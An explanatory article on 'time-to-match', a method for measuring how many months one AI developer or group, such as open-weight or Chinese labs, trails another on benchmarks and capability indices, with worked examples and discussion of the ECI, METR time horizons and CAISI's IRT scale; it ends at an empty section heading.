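# Time-to-match: measuring how many months one AI developer is behind another

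## Models, tests and the question of who is behind

Time-to-match measures how many months one artificial intelligence (AI) developer is behind another. An analyst picks a test and a score, looks up when each developer first reached that score, and counts the months in between. Headline figures such as "open models are four months behind" or "China is eight months behind" come from some version of this calculation.

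Time-to-match compares when two developers reach the same score, called the threshold. The leader is the developer that reached it first, and the follower is the one whose delay the analyst wants to know. The time-to-match lag is the number of months between the two dates. Leader and follower can also be groups, such as all American developers and all Chinese ones. A group's frontier on a given date is the best score that any of its models has reached by then.

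Time-to-match is calculated by subtracting one date from another. Most of the possible errors arise earlier, in determining the dates and scores.

### Releases, benchmarks and scores

A model here is a large neural network that a developer has trained on text and other data, and that people use through products such as ChatGPT. A release is the moment the developer makes a particular version available to outsiders. One name often covers several versions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released versions of its GPT-4o model in May, August and November 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and a somewhat better R1 in May.

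Even a single version can have two plausible dates. The research group Epoch AI lists two for OpenAI's o3 in the model data it published with its October 2025 estimate of the lag. The publication date is December 20, 2024, when OpenAI announced the model and some of its results, and the version release date is April 16, 2025, when the public got to use it. The two dates are almost four months apart, which is longer than the average lag of about three months that Epoch AI reported.

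A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When Epoch AI runs it, it tells the model to think step by step and finish with a line containing the word "ANSWER" and a letter. The score is the percentage of questions where that letter is correct. In Epoch AI's runs, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, scored 56%, and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released a month later, scored 51%.

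Each GPQA question has four options, so blind guessing should earn about 25%, yet Mistral 7B, a small French model, scored 14%. Most likely, many of its replies did not end in the required form, and the scoring rule gave them no credit. A low score can therefore reflect formatting errors as well as wrong answers about physics.

Other benchmarks set practical tasks, such as fixing a software bug. For these, the tester needs additional software that gives the model the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and lets it try again. The same model can do well with one such set-up and badly with another, so the score measures the model and the set-up together.

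A model's score also depends on the computing budget. Recent models can reason at length before answering, and the tester decides how much reasoning to allow, usually as a number of tokens (fragments of words). Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the October 2025 data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.2 in its basic setting, 138.2 with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens, 139.0 with 32,000 and 139.1 with 64,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more, rising from 138.0 without extended reasoning to 142.4 with 32,000 tokens. By comparison, the average gap between the best open and the best closed models at the time was about seven points. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lower at high effort (148.5) than at medium effort (150.0), though the difference is probably noise.

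Anyone comparing two developers has to check that both models were tested with similar budgets. If testers give the follower's model a much smaller budget than the leader's, the follower will seem to catch up later than it did.

### Open-weight and closed models

Training a model produces its weights, long lists of numbers that determine how it responds. If the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight, and people with suitable hardware can run it and modify it. The weights of a closed model stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests to them. The developer can therefore refuse a request, watch for misuse, correct a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model.

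Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source, although people often use the words interchangeably. Meta calls its Llama models open-source, but as TIME reported in November 2024, the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the training data and code, which Meta does not release. Many open-weight models come with conditions. Meta's licence for Llama prohibits military use, for instance, though such terms are hard to enforce once someone has the files. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a panel of experts wrote for governments, points out that nobody can recall all the copies of a downloadable model or make sure they all receive safety updates.

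The two most common comparisons are open against closed models and China against the United States. They largely coincide because, as Epoch AI notes in its comparison of the two countries, nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight while the American models at the frontier are closed. Two exceptions are OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, and Qwen3-Max, a closed model that the Chinese company Alibaba released a month later. Neither made much difference to the comparisons. In Epoch AI's data, gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6, well below the 145.3 of an open-weight Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released in July, and Qwen3-Max only equalled that July model.

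The overlap between open models and Chinese models is fairly recent. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the open models that people argued about were once almost always Meta's Llamas, and later they all came from China. In a series that measures how far open models lag closed ones from 2023 onward, the developers who are behind therefore change over time.

This helps to explain two figures from Epoch AI that look inconsistent. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, whereas its October 2025 average for open-weight models was about three months. The strongest open-weight model with an ECI score in the October data was itself Chinese, the May version of DeepSeek's R1, so the difference does not mean that a developer outside China had an open model four months ahead of China's best. Both calculations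 also have the same longest wait, the 14 months it took to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In the open-weight calculation, DeepSeek-V2 ended that wait, and because it is also Chinese, the two series seem to include the same event. Part of the difference between the averages comes from the Llama models, which count as open-weight but not as Chinese, and part comes from Epoch AI's use of different rules for averaging and for deciding when a follower had caught up.

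### Why people want the answer in months

The same results also give a score gap, the difference in points between leader and follower on a single date. A score gap is easier to calculate, but seven points on an index mean little to someone who does not work with it. A gap in months can be compared with the time other things take, such as passing a law or repairing software.

Governments look at the lag to judge export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a growing lag would suggest that the restrictions are working. A short lag is harder to interpret, because developers with little computing power can make up for some of the shortage by using what they have more efficiently, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI discussed in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026).

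People who defend computer systems, or who plan against other kinds of misuse, want to know how long they have before a capability that exists only in closed models is free to download. An October 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, for example, describes how GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

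The gap between open and closed models also matters to regulators. Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos told TIME that if it widens, frontier safety policy can focus on closed models, which are easier to regulate. If it narrows, she said, governments will have to think much harder about open models.

Forecasters ask whether one developer's lead could become decisive, meaning large enough that nobody else could catch up afterwards. Recent leads have been short. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of its index for about a year, and that the next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. (A model also loses the top place when its own developer releases a better one, so these periods are not the same thing as a rival's lag.)

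### Estimates since 2024

In November 2024 TIME reported on an Epoch AI study that compared the benchmark results and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Ben Cottier, who led the study, said that the best open model was on par with closed ones, "but with a lag of about one year". In the most widely repeated example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the capabilities of GPT-4 when it was released in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4.

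The lag of "about one year" varied widely from test to test. In a later summary of the same study, Epoch AI gave the lag as six months on GPQA Diamond and 20 months on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, cites the study's range as 5 to 22 months. The two accounts differ slightly, but in both, the lag on one test was more than three times the lag on another.

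DeepSeek narrowed the gap before Meta released Llama 4, the model observers had thought might do so. In late 2024 the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, trailed OpenAI's o1 by 29 percentage points on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI found it only two points behind the best model on that test. Llama 4 followed in April and disappointed. The stronger of the two versions in Epoch AI's data scored 133.5, lower than an update of DeepSeek's V3 from the month before.

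Luke Emberson's *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, written for Epoch AI in October 2025, estimated the average lag at 3.5 months. The uncertainty was wide, since the 90% interval ran from just over one month to more than five. Emberson cautioned that the gap at that moment probably looked larger than it was, because several new open models did not yet have enough results for a score.

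The fall in the estimated lag from a year to three months within a year was surely partly real, given what R1 did, but the two estimates are not directly comparable. The October 2025 figure was an average over a period going back to GPT-4, so it covered part of the same period as the 2024 study. It was based on a composite index, while the earlier study used separate benchmarks. The newer method also counted a follower as level whenever the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Under that rule DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, matched GPT-4, with 126, in May 2024, two months before the Llama release that the earlier study counted as the match.

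A single release can have two correct lags, depending on which leading model sets the threshold. If the threshold is GPT-4's level, Meta was 16 months behind when it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. But on Epoch AI's index, the model was on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, which Anthropic had released only a month earlier. By that threshold, Meta was one month behind.

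The estimates have not converged since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks, a range loose enough to fit almost every other figure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that China was about eight months behind. Interconnects puts the gap between open and closed models at about six months and describes it as steady. This assessment perhaps deserves some extra weight because its author is a self-described advocate of open models and would presumably have preferred to report that they were catching up.

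Even a single research group's estimates vary. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind on its general index since January. By October, it had also reported lags of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months on an index of cyber capabilities.

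## How the time to match is calculated

A developer's frontier is its best score to date on the chosen test, so it does not fall when a new release scores lower. For example, in the data Epoch AI used for a September 2026 analysis, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored four points lower on the ECI than the March version, and OpenAI's frontier stayed at the March score.

Let T(s) be the first date on which a developer's frontier stood at score s or higher. The time-to-match lag at s is then:

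lag(s) = T_follower(s) − T_leader(s)

Subtracting the dates gives the lag in days, and dividing by 30.4, the average number of days in a month, converts it to months. Both dates depend on s, so the same two developers can have a different lag at every score. If only the leader has reached s, the follower has no date yet, and the lag is an open gap that grows by a day every day. A negative lag means that the supposed follower reached s first. This has not happened between China and the United States on the ECI, because, as Epoch AI found, American developers have built every model at the index's frontier since 2023.

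*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag using the composite index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, scored 51. The first closed model to score at least 51 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on March 5. The releases were 103 days apart, so the lag at a score of 51 is 3.4 months.

### From a list of releases to a lag

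The analyst first chooses a test with scores for models from both sides. This choice alone can double the measured lag. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on the ECI, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed on November 18, 2025. That puts GLM-5.2 almost seven months behind on the ECI, compared with 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index.

The analyst then lists every release with its date and score. The dates must be of the same kind for both developers, either announcement or public release. The scores should also come from a single edition of the test, because Epoch AI recalculates its index as new results arrive. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro moved from 159.4 in the May 2026 data to 161.7 in the September data, while other models moved down. Using May scores for one developer and September scores for the other could introduce an error of two points, or about two months at the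 recent pace of progress.

Next, the analyst sorts each list by date and keeps only the releases that scored higher than every earlier release on the same side. Of the 324 open-weight models that yaroslavvb tracked, 23 set a new open record. This step can need some judgement. A 24th model, a small one called Solar Mini, would have qualified in early 2024, but yaroslavvb excluded it by hand. The index uses tests hard enough for today's models, so models from that period all score near the bottom, and it ranked Solar Mini above open models that were clearly stronger.

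The analyst must also choose one or more thresholds. Some people use a series of fixed scores. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which analyzes results on WeirdML (a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems), draws a horizontal line for each accuracy level from the first closed model to reach it to the first open one. Yaroslavvb instead uses the score of each record-setting open model as the threshold and looks back for the first closed model that had reached it.

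The last step is to measure, for each threshold, the time from the day the leader's frontier reaches it to the day the follower's frontier does. A model reaches a threshold by scoring at or above it, so a release that raises the frontier from 55% to 70% reaches 56%, 60% and 70% on the same day.

### A worked example

Suppose a leader has released four models and a follower has released three, each on the first day of a month. Their scores on a test with a maximum of 100% are below. All the numbers are invented.

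| Release date | Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Leader | L1 | 40% |
| May 2025 | Follower | F1 | 38% |
| June 2025 | Leader | L2 | 55% |
| October 2025 | Leader | L3 | 70% |
| December 2025 | Follower | F2 | 60% |
| March 2026 | Leader | L4 | 78% |
| April 2026 | Follower | F3 | 72% |

Every release beats its developer's previous one, so all seven belong to a frontier. An analyst who works on July 1, 2026, and picks six thresholds would get these lags:

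| Threshold | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | January 2025 (L1) | May 2025 (F1) | 4 months |
| 40% | January 2025 (L1) | December 2025 (F2) | 11 months |
| 50% | June 2025 (L2) | December 2025 (F2) | 6 months |
| 60% | October 2025 (L3) | December 2025 (F2) | 2 months |
| 70% | October 2025 (L3) | April 2026 (F3) | 6 months |
| 75% | March 2026 (L4) | not yet | open, 4 months so far |

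The completed lags range from two to 11 months, and each is correct. The lag at 40% is 11 months because F1 missed the threshold by two points and the follower released nothing else until December. F1 would have met a 38% threshold in May, making the lag four months. The lag at 60% is only two months because the leader had no model scoring between 55% and 70%, so it did not reach 60% until October, two months before the follower did.

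Like Llama 3.1 405B, the follower's latest release, F3, has two very different lags. It scored 72%, which the leader first reached one month earlier with L4. At 70%, the lag is six months.

Averaging the lags helps, but the result depends on which thresholds are included. The mean of the five completed lags in the table is 5.8 months, while using every whole-number score from 35% to 72% would give a mean of 5.3 months. Both calculations leave out the open gap because nobody yet knows how long it will last.

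### The gap in time and the gap in score

On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the time-to-match lag is the horizontal distance between the two frontiers, and the score gap is the vertical distance. In the example, the score gap was 18 points on March 1, 2026, when L4 came out, and 6 points a month later, after F3 came out.

The two distances are related through the leader's rate of progress. Suppose the leader improves by a steady r points a month, and the follower repeats the same path some months later. Then:

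score gap = r × lag, and so lag = score gap ÷ r

If the leader gains one point a month and the follower is eight months behind, the score gap is eight points. If the leader then slows to half a point a month and the follower stays on the same path eight months behind, the score gap eventually falls to four points. A shrinking score gap may therefore reflect a slower leader rather than a follower that is catching up.

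Real frontiers move in steps, which makes the relation much rougher. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. That difference of 0.3 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. By contrast, the frontier rose six points in just over three months between OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December.

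### Percentage gaps

Many widely quoted comparisons of China and the United States give the score gap as a percentage. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the gap between the two countries' best models had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026.

That figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the highest-rated Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

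This percentage is hard to interpret because only the differences between such ratings are meaningful. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters should prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change that forecast, but it would reduce the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. The AI Index reports the best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open one as 3.3% in its highlights and 3.4% in the main text, probably because one calculation divides by the closed model's rating and the other by the open model's.

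The ratings allow a rough conversion to months. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, a gain of 98 points in 13 months, or about 7.5 a month. At that pace, gaining 39 points takes about five months. Progress on Arena used to be slower. OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points in the spring of 2023, so the best American rating rose only about four points a month from then until February 2025, and gaining 39 points would have taken about ten months. A five-month lag is fairly short, but "effectively closed" seems too strong.

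Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, also measures the gap between Chinese and American models as a percentage. It put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap was about 3% by October, down from 15% early in the year. The latest fall followed the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in September.

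The scores behind the 3% appear in a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). On LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and practical tasks, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. The gap is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of Anthropic's score. The percentage gap is larger if one compares the points each model missed. DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 out of 100 points, 14% more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's missed.

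To convert the 2.3-point gap into a lag, we need the date on which an American model first scored 81.1. If the best American score had been rising by a point a month, the lag would be a little over two months. If it had taken a year to rise from 81.1 to 83.4, the lag would be a year. The fall from 15% to 3% is also ambiguous, because it could come from faster Chinese progress, slower American progress on this test, or both.

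The China Daily article also includes an estimate in months from Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind since. This estimate may well be reasonable, but Zhang did not derive it from the 3%, which cannot be converted into months without the leader's rate of progress.

### Converting index points to months

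Epoch AI publishes such a rate for its own index. It fitted a straight line through the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models that reason at length, and June 2026, and found a slope of 14 points a year. For ten record-setting models without extended reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the slope was six points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the frontier as a whole and found a 90% acceleration beginning in April 2024. The date and size of the change depend on the method, but both analyses show that the frontier now moves roughly twice as fast as it did in 2023.

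In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average eight ECI points below the closed frontier. At 14 points a year, the conversion is:

8 points ÷ 14 points a year = 0.57 years, or about 7 months

At the older pace of six points a year, eight points would correspond to 16 months.

But when Epoch AI measured the lag directly from dates, it got four months for the same period. Most of the difference comes from its matching rule, which again ignored differences that were not statistically significant. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months, close to the seven from the conversion. The two methods are unlikely to agree exactly, because scores rise in steps and the conversion treats them as rising steadily.

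The October 2025 estimate shows the same discrepancy more clearly. Epoch AI's average score gap is seven points and the average lag is three months. To gain seven points in three months, the frontier would have to move at 28 points a year, twice the faster of the two fitted rates. Points and months given in the same sentence are therefore not necessarily conversions of each other.

Converting a score gap into months works better for some releases than for others. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on July 16, 2026, scored 157.3, which was 5.2 points below the frontier. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, that is 4.4 months. The first American model to score at least 157.3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, also 4.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2, released a month before Kimi K3, was 10.5 points behind, which converts to nine months, but the release dates put the lag at almost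 seven. The conversion overestimated the lag because the frontier had been rising faster than 14 points a year since Gemini 3 Pro.

The agreement for Kimi K3 is partly luck. In Epoch AI's data, the 90% confidence interval for its score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and that five-point range corresponds to more than four months at the recent pace. Subtracting the dates is better when both are available. Converting a score gap into months is useful when a source gives only the gap, provided the rate comes from the same test and roughly the same period.

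### Equal lags and unequal ability

A lag in months is easy to compare across years, but the same lag can represent very different amounts of progress. When ECI scores rise by six points a year, a developer that is eight months behind trails by four points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When scores rise by 14 points a year, it trails by more than nine, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

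The lag of open models could have halved without these models getting any closer in ability. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the lag at about one year, and the strict version of its 2026 estimate was six months. Very roughly, a year at the old pace of progress is six points, and six months at the new pace is seven. This is only an illustration, because the 2024 study used separate benchmarks.

The effect is larger for quantities that grow exponentially. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long they take skilled people. If this length doubles every D months, the leader can complete tasks 2^(m/D) times as long as those a follower m months behind can complete.

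With a doubling time of seven months, an eight-month lag means the leader can complete tasks about 2.2 times as long as the follower can. If the follower can complete one-hour tasks, the leader can complete tasks of about two hours and 12 minutes. Epoch AI reports that METR's trend sped up by 40% in October 2024. An acceleration of that size would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months and raise the ratio to three. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio is about 4.7, and the leader can complete tasks of about four hours and 40 minutes. If the follower stayed exactly eight months behind as the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, the tasks it could complete would go from almost half as long as the leader's to about a fifth as long.

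## The tests and indices used as yardsticks

An analyst can measure a lag with a single test or a composite index such as the ECI. Scores on a single test are easier to understand. An index depends less on the quirks of any one test, but its scores come from a statistical procedure, and a different procedure can give a different lag.

The measured lag also depends on who ran the tests. Developers usually publish scores when they release a model, and they decide which tests to report and how to run them. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, and put it about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months.

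### Single tests

GPQA Diamond is a common choice because scores exist for nearly every notable model of the past few years. It has 198 questions, each worth about half a percentage point. The questions are public and anyone can run the test, so many published scores come from the developers themselves. Epoch AI and CAISI run it independently. Epoch AI averages 16 runs of the whole set for each model, which reduces the effect of luck. In CAISI's runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90%, a difference of about 12 questions. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA results, which suggests that CAISI's copy of the model was working properly.

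FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which are close to research level. Epoch AI created the test and runs it, so the scores do not depend on developers' reports. But OpenAI has had access to problems from the test. If that has inflated OpenAI's scores, followers look further behind on FrontierMath than they are.

ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with puzzles made of coloured grids. The model sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the test on a "semi-private" set of unpublished puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI ran the same set and got 79% for GPT-5.5 and 63% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's official scores for both models are about six points higher, even though neither organisation was testing its own model.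 The difference is at least partly because CAISI averages the puzzles differently. An analyst who took the leader's score from the foundation and the follower's from CAISI would mistakenly add about six points to the gap.

SWE-bench Verified gives a model real programming problems from open-source software projects, and the model has to change the code so that it passes automatic checks. Developers report most of the well-known scores themselves, each using its own set-up. CAISI also runs the test, with a fixed token budget, and says its scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and budget. Its highest score in the DeepSeek evaluation was 81%, for GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported 93.9% for its Claude Mythos Preview the same month, according to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*. Mythos Preview may well be better at programming,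 but these two scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the model rather than the set-up.

### METR's time horizons

METR reports a length of time rather than a percentage. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate how long a human expert takes to complete each task. They then have an AI model attempt the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

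p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is how long the task takes a human, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) is 50%, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the model's time horizon. A model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 1 would complete 73% of two-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks.

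METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest horizons of public models are now up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

METR runs all of these tests itself, so the horizons are not self-reported. But METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. It also changes the tasks from time to time. For the January 2026 edition, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks by 34% and re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had already tested. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend.

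The human times are a weak point. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, but some tasks had few successful attempts, and METR had to estimate times for tasks nobody completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

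An error of this kind should have little effect on a lag. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the follower still reaches the leader's old level on the same date. An error that affects only one model distorts the lag much more. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in one model's horizon changes the lag by more than four months.

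### Item response theory and CAISI's scale

A plain average of test scores works badly when models have taken different tests, because a model that took only easy ones would come out ahead. Exam designers had the same problem when students sat different papers, and developed item response theory (IRT) to deal with it. IRT estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, on one scale. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, before any model attempts it, whereas IRT estimates difficulty from the test results. A question that only the strongest models get right must be hard, and a model that gets hard questions right must be strong.

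CAISI uses the simplest version, in which each question has only one parameter, its difficulty:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the difficulty of the question, and p is the chance that the model answers correctly. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on the individual questions of 16 benchmarks.

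CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving any given task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model with a 50% chance on some task (odds of 1) would have a 75% chance (odds of 3) if it gained 200 points and a 90% chance (odds of 9) if it gained 400. This is very close to the scale of chess ratings, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten. CAISI calls its estimates "Elo" after those ratings, although the models don't play against each other.

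The results for four models from the DeepSeek evaluation show what goes into the number:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
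| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% | no score |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| **All five** | **CAISI's estimate of ability** | **1260** | **999** | **800** | **749** |

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

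IRT can also be used when some results are missing. CAISI gave DeepSeek's model only some of the cyber tasks and used the fitted difficulties to estimate its score on the rest, so the 32% in the table is partly an estimate.

In this calculation, CAISI chose to weight the five domains equally, and to weight the benchmarks equally within each domain. If the nine benchmarks in the table were the only ones, the cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 would each have a weight of 20%, and each mathematics test less than 7%. The three tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro is far behind GPT-5.5 (the cyber test, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another language) would make up half the total weight. On the other six, it is at most seven points behind. Equal weights for domains are reasonable, and CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, but someone who cared mainly about mathematics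 would get a much smaller gap from the same data.

Under the one-parameter formula, also known as the Rasch model, if two AI models take the same questions with the same weights, their estimated abilities depend only on how many questions each got right, not on which ones. The probability of a whole set of answers is a product in which every correct answer contributes a factor of e^(θ−δ), and every answer, right or wrong, contributes a factor of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(θ−δ)). The answers therefore affect the estimate of θ only through the number of correct ones. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, gives this property as one reason the Rasch model has a special status among theories of measurement.

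### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI fits its index to overall test scores rather than individual questions, and it gives each test a slope as well as a difficulty. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI score. D is the test's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point.

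WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A developer whose models go from 140 to 150 on the ECI should see its WeirdML score rise from 39% to 59% and its ARC-AGI score from 25% to 72%. To get from 20% to 80% on a test, a model has to gain 2 × ln 4 ÷ slope points, or about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the frontier would take two and a half years to cover that range on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. A steep test separates models of similar ability well, but only near its own difficulty.

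The index draws on 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few or no tests in common. But models from the years in between were tested on some of both the older and newer tests, and their results show how much harder the newer ones are.

Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. It has to fix two scores because test results don't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. For instance, adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI estimates everything in a single calculation, so past scores shift when new results arrive.

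The calculation also estimates how noisy each test is, assuming that the noise shrinks as scores approach zero or 100%. If scores near 50% on a test typically miss the expected value by ten points, scores near 90% should miss it by about six. Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four test scores between 10% and 90%, since it is hard to judge how good a model is from scores close to zero or 100%.

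Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that scores for a number of older tests came from developers' own reports, and that developers may have picked results that make their models look good. Epoch AI's own test runs and independent leaderboards reduce the problem. Google is one of the developers that Epoch AI ranks, and Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index. Some of Google DeepMind's safety researchers also worked on the paper. Epoch AI says the index itself is its own independent product.

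### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis' index is a weighted average of test results, not an estimate of an underlying ability, and the company's staff choose the weights. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which uses nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25% of the index, and each evaluation counts for between 5% and 15%. For example, a set of 91 business tasks called AA-Briefcase counts for 15%, while a set of 1,000 difficult exam-style questions counts for 10%. The company runs every evaluation itself under the same conditions instead of using scores reported by developers.

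The scaling of scores affects the result, as the weights do. AA-Briefcase produces ratings like those in chess, and Artificial Analysis converts them to fractions by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A model that gains 100 rating points therefore gains 0.75 points on the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain in rating would add 1.5 points.

A weighted average also ignores difficulty, so within a test, a question that every model can answer counts as much as one that almost none can. The ECI accounts for difficulty better, and it can score models that have not taken every test. Artificial Analysis needs every model to take every test, and it has to start a new version when it replaces tests. In June 2026 it was using version 4.1, whose scores are not comparable with those of version 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

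*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an essay about Moonshot's Kimi K3, argues against using this index to measure general ability, though it considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the weight in the version it discusses. The essay prefers the ECI for measuring lags because nobody sets the ECI's weights by hand.

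Epoch AI does not set a weight for each test in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but it does choose which tests to include. An index with ten mathematics tests and two programming tests would lean towards mathematics whatever the formula. Artificial Analysis does set weights, but it publishes them, so anyone can read them and disagree.

### Equal scores and different strengths

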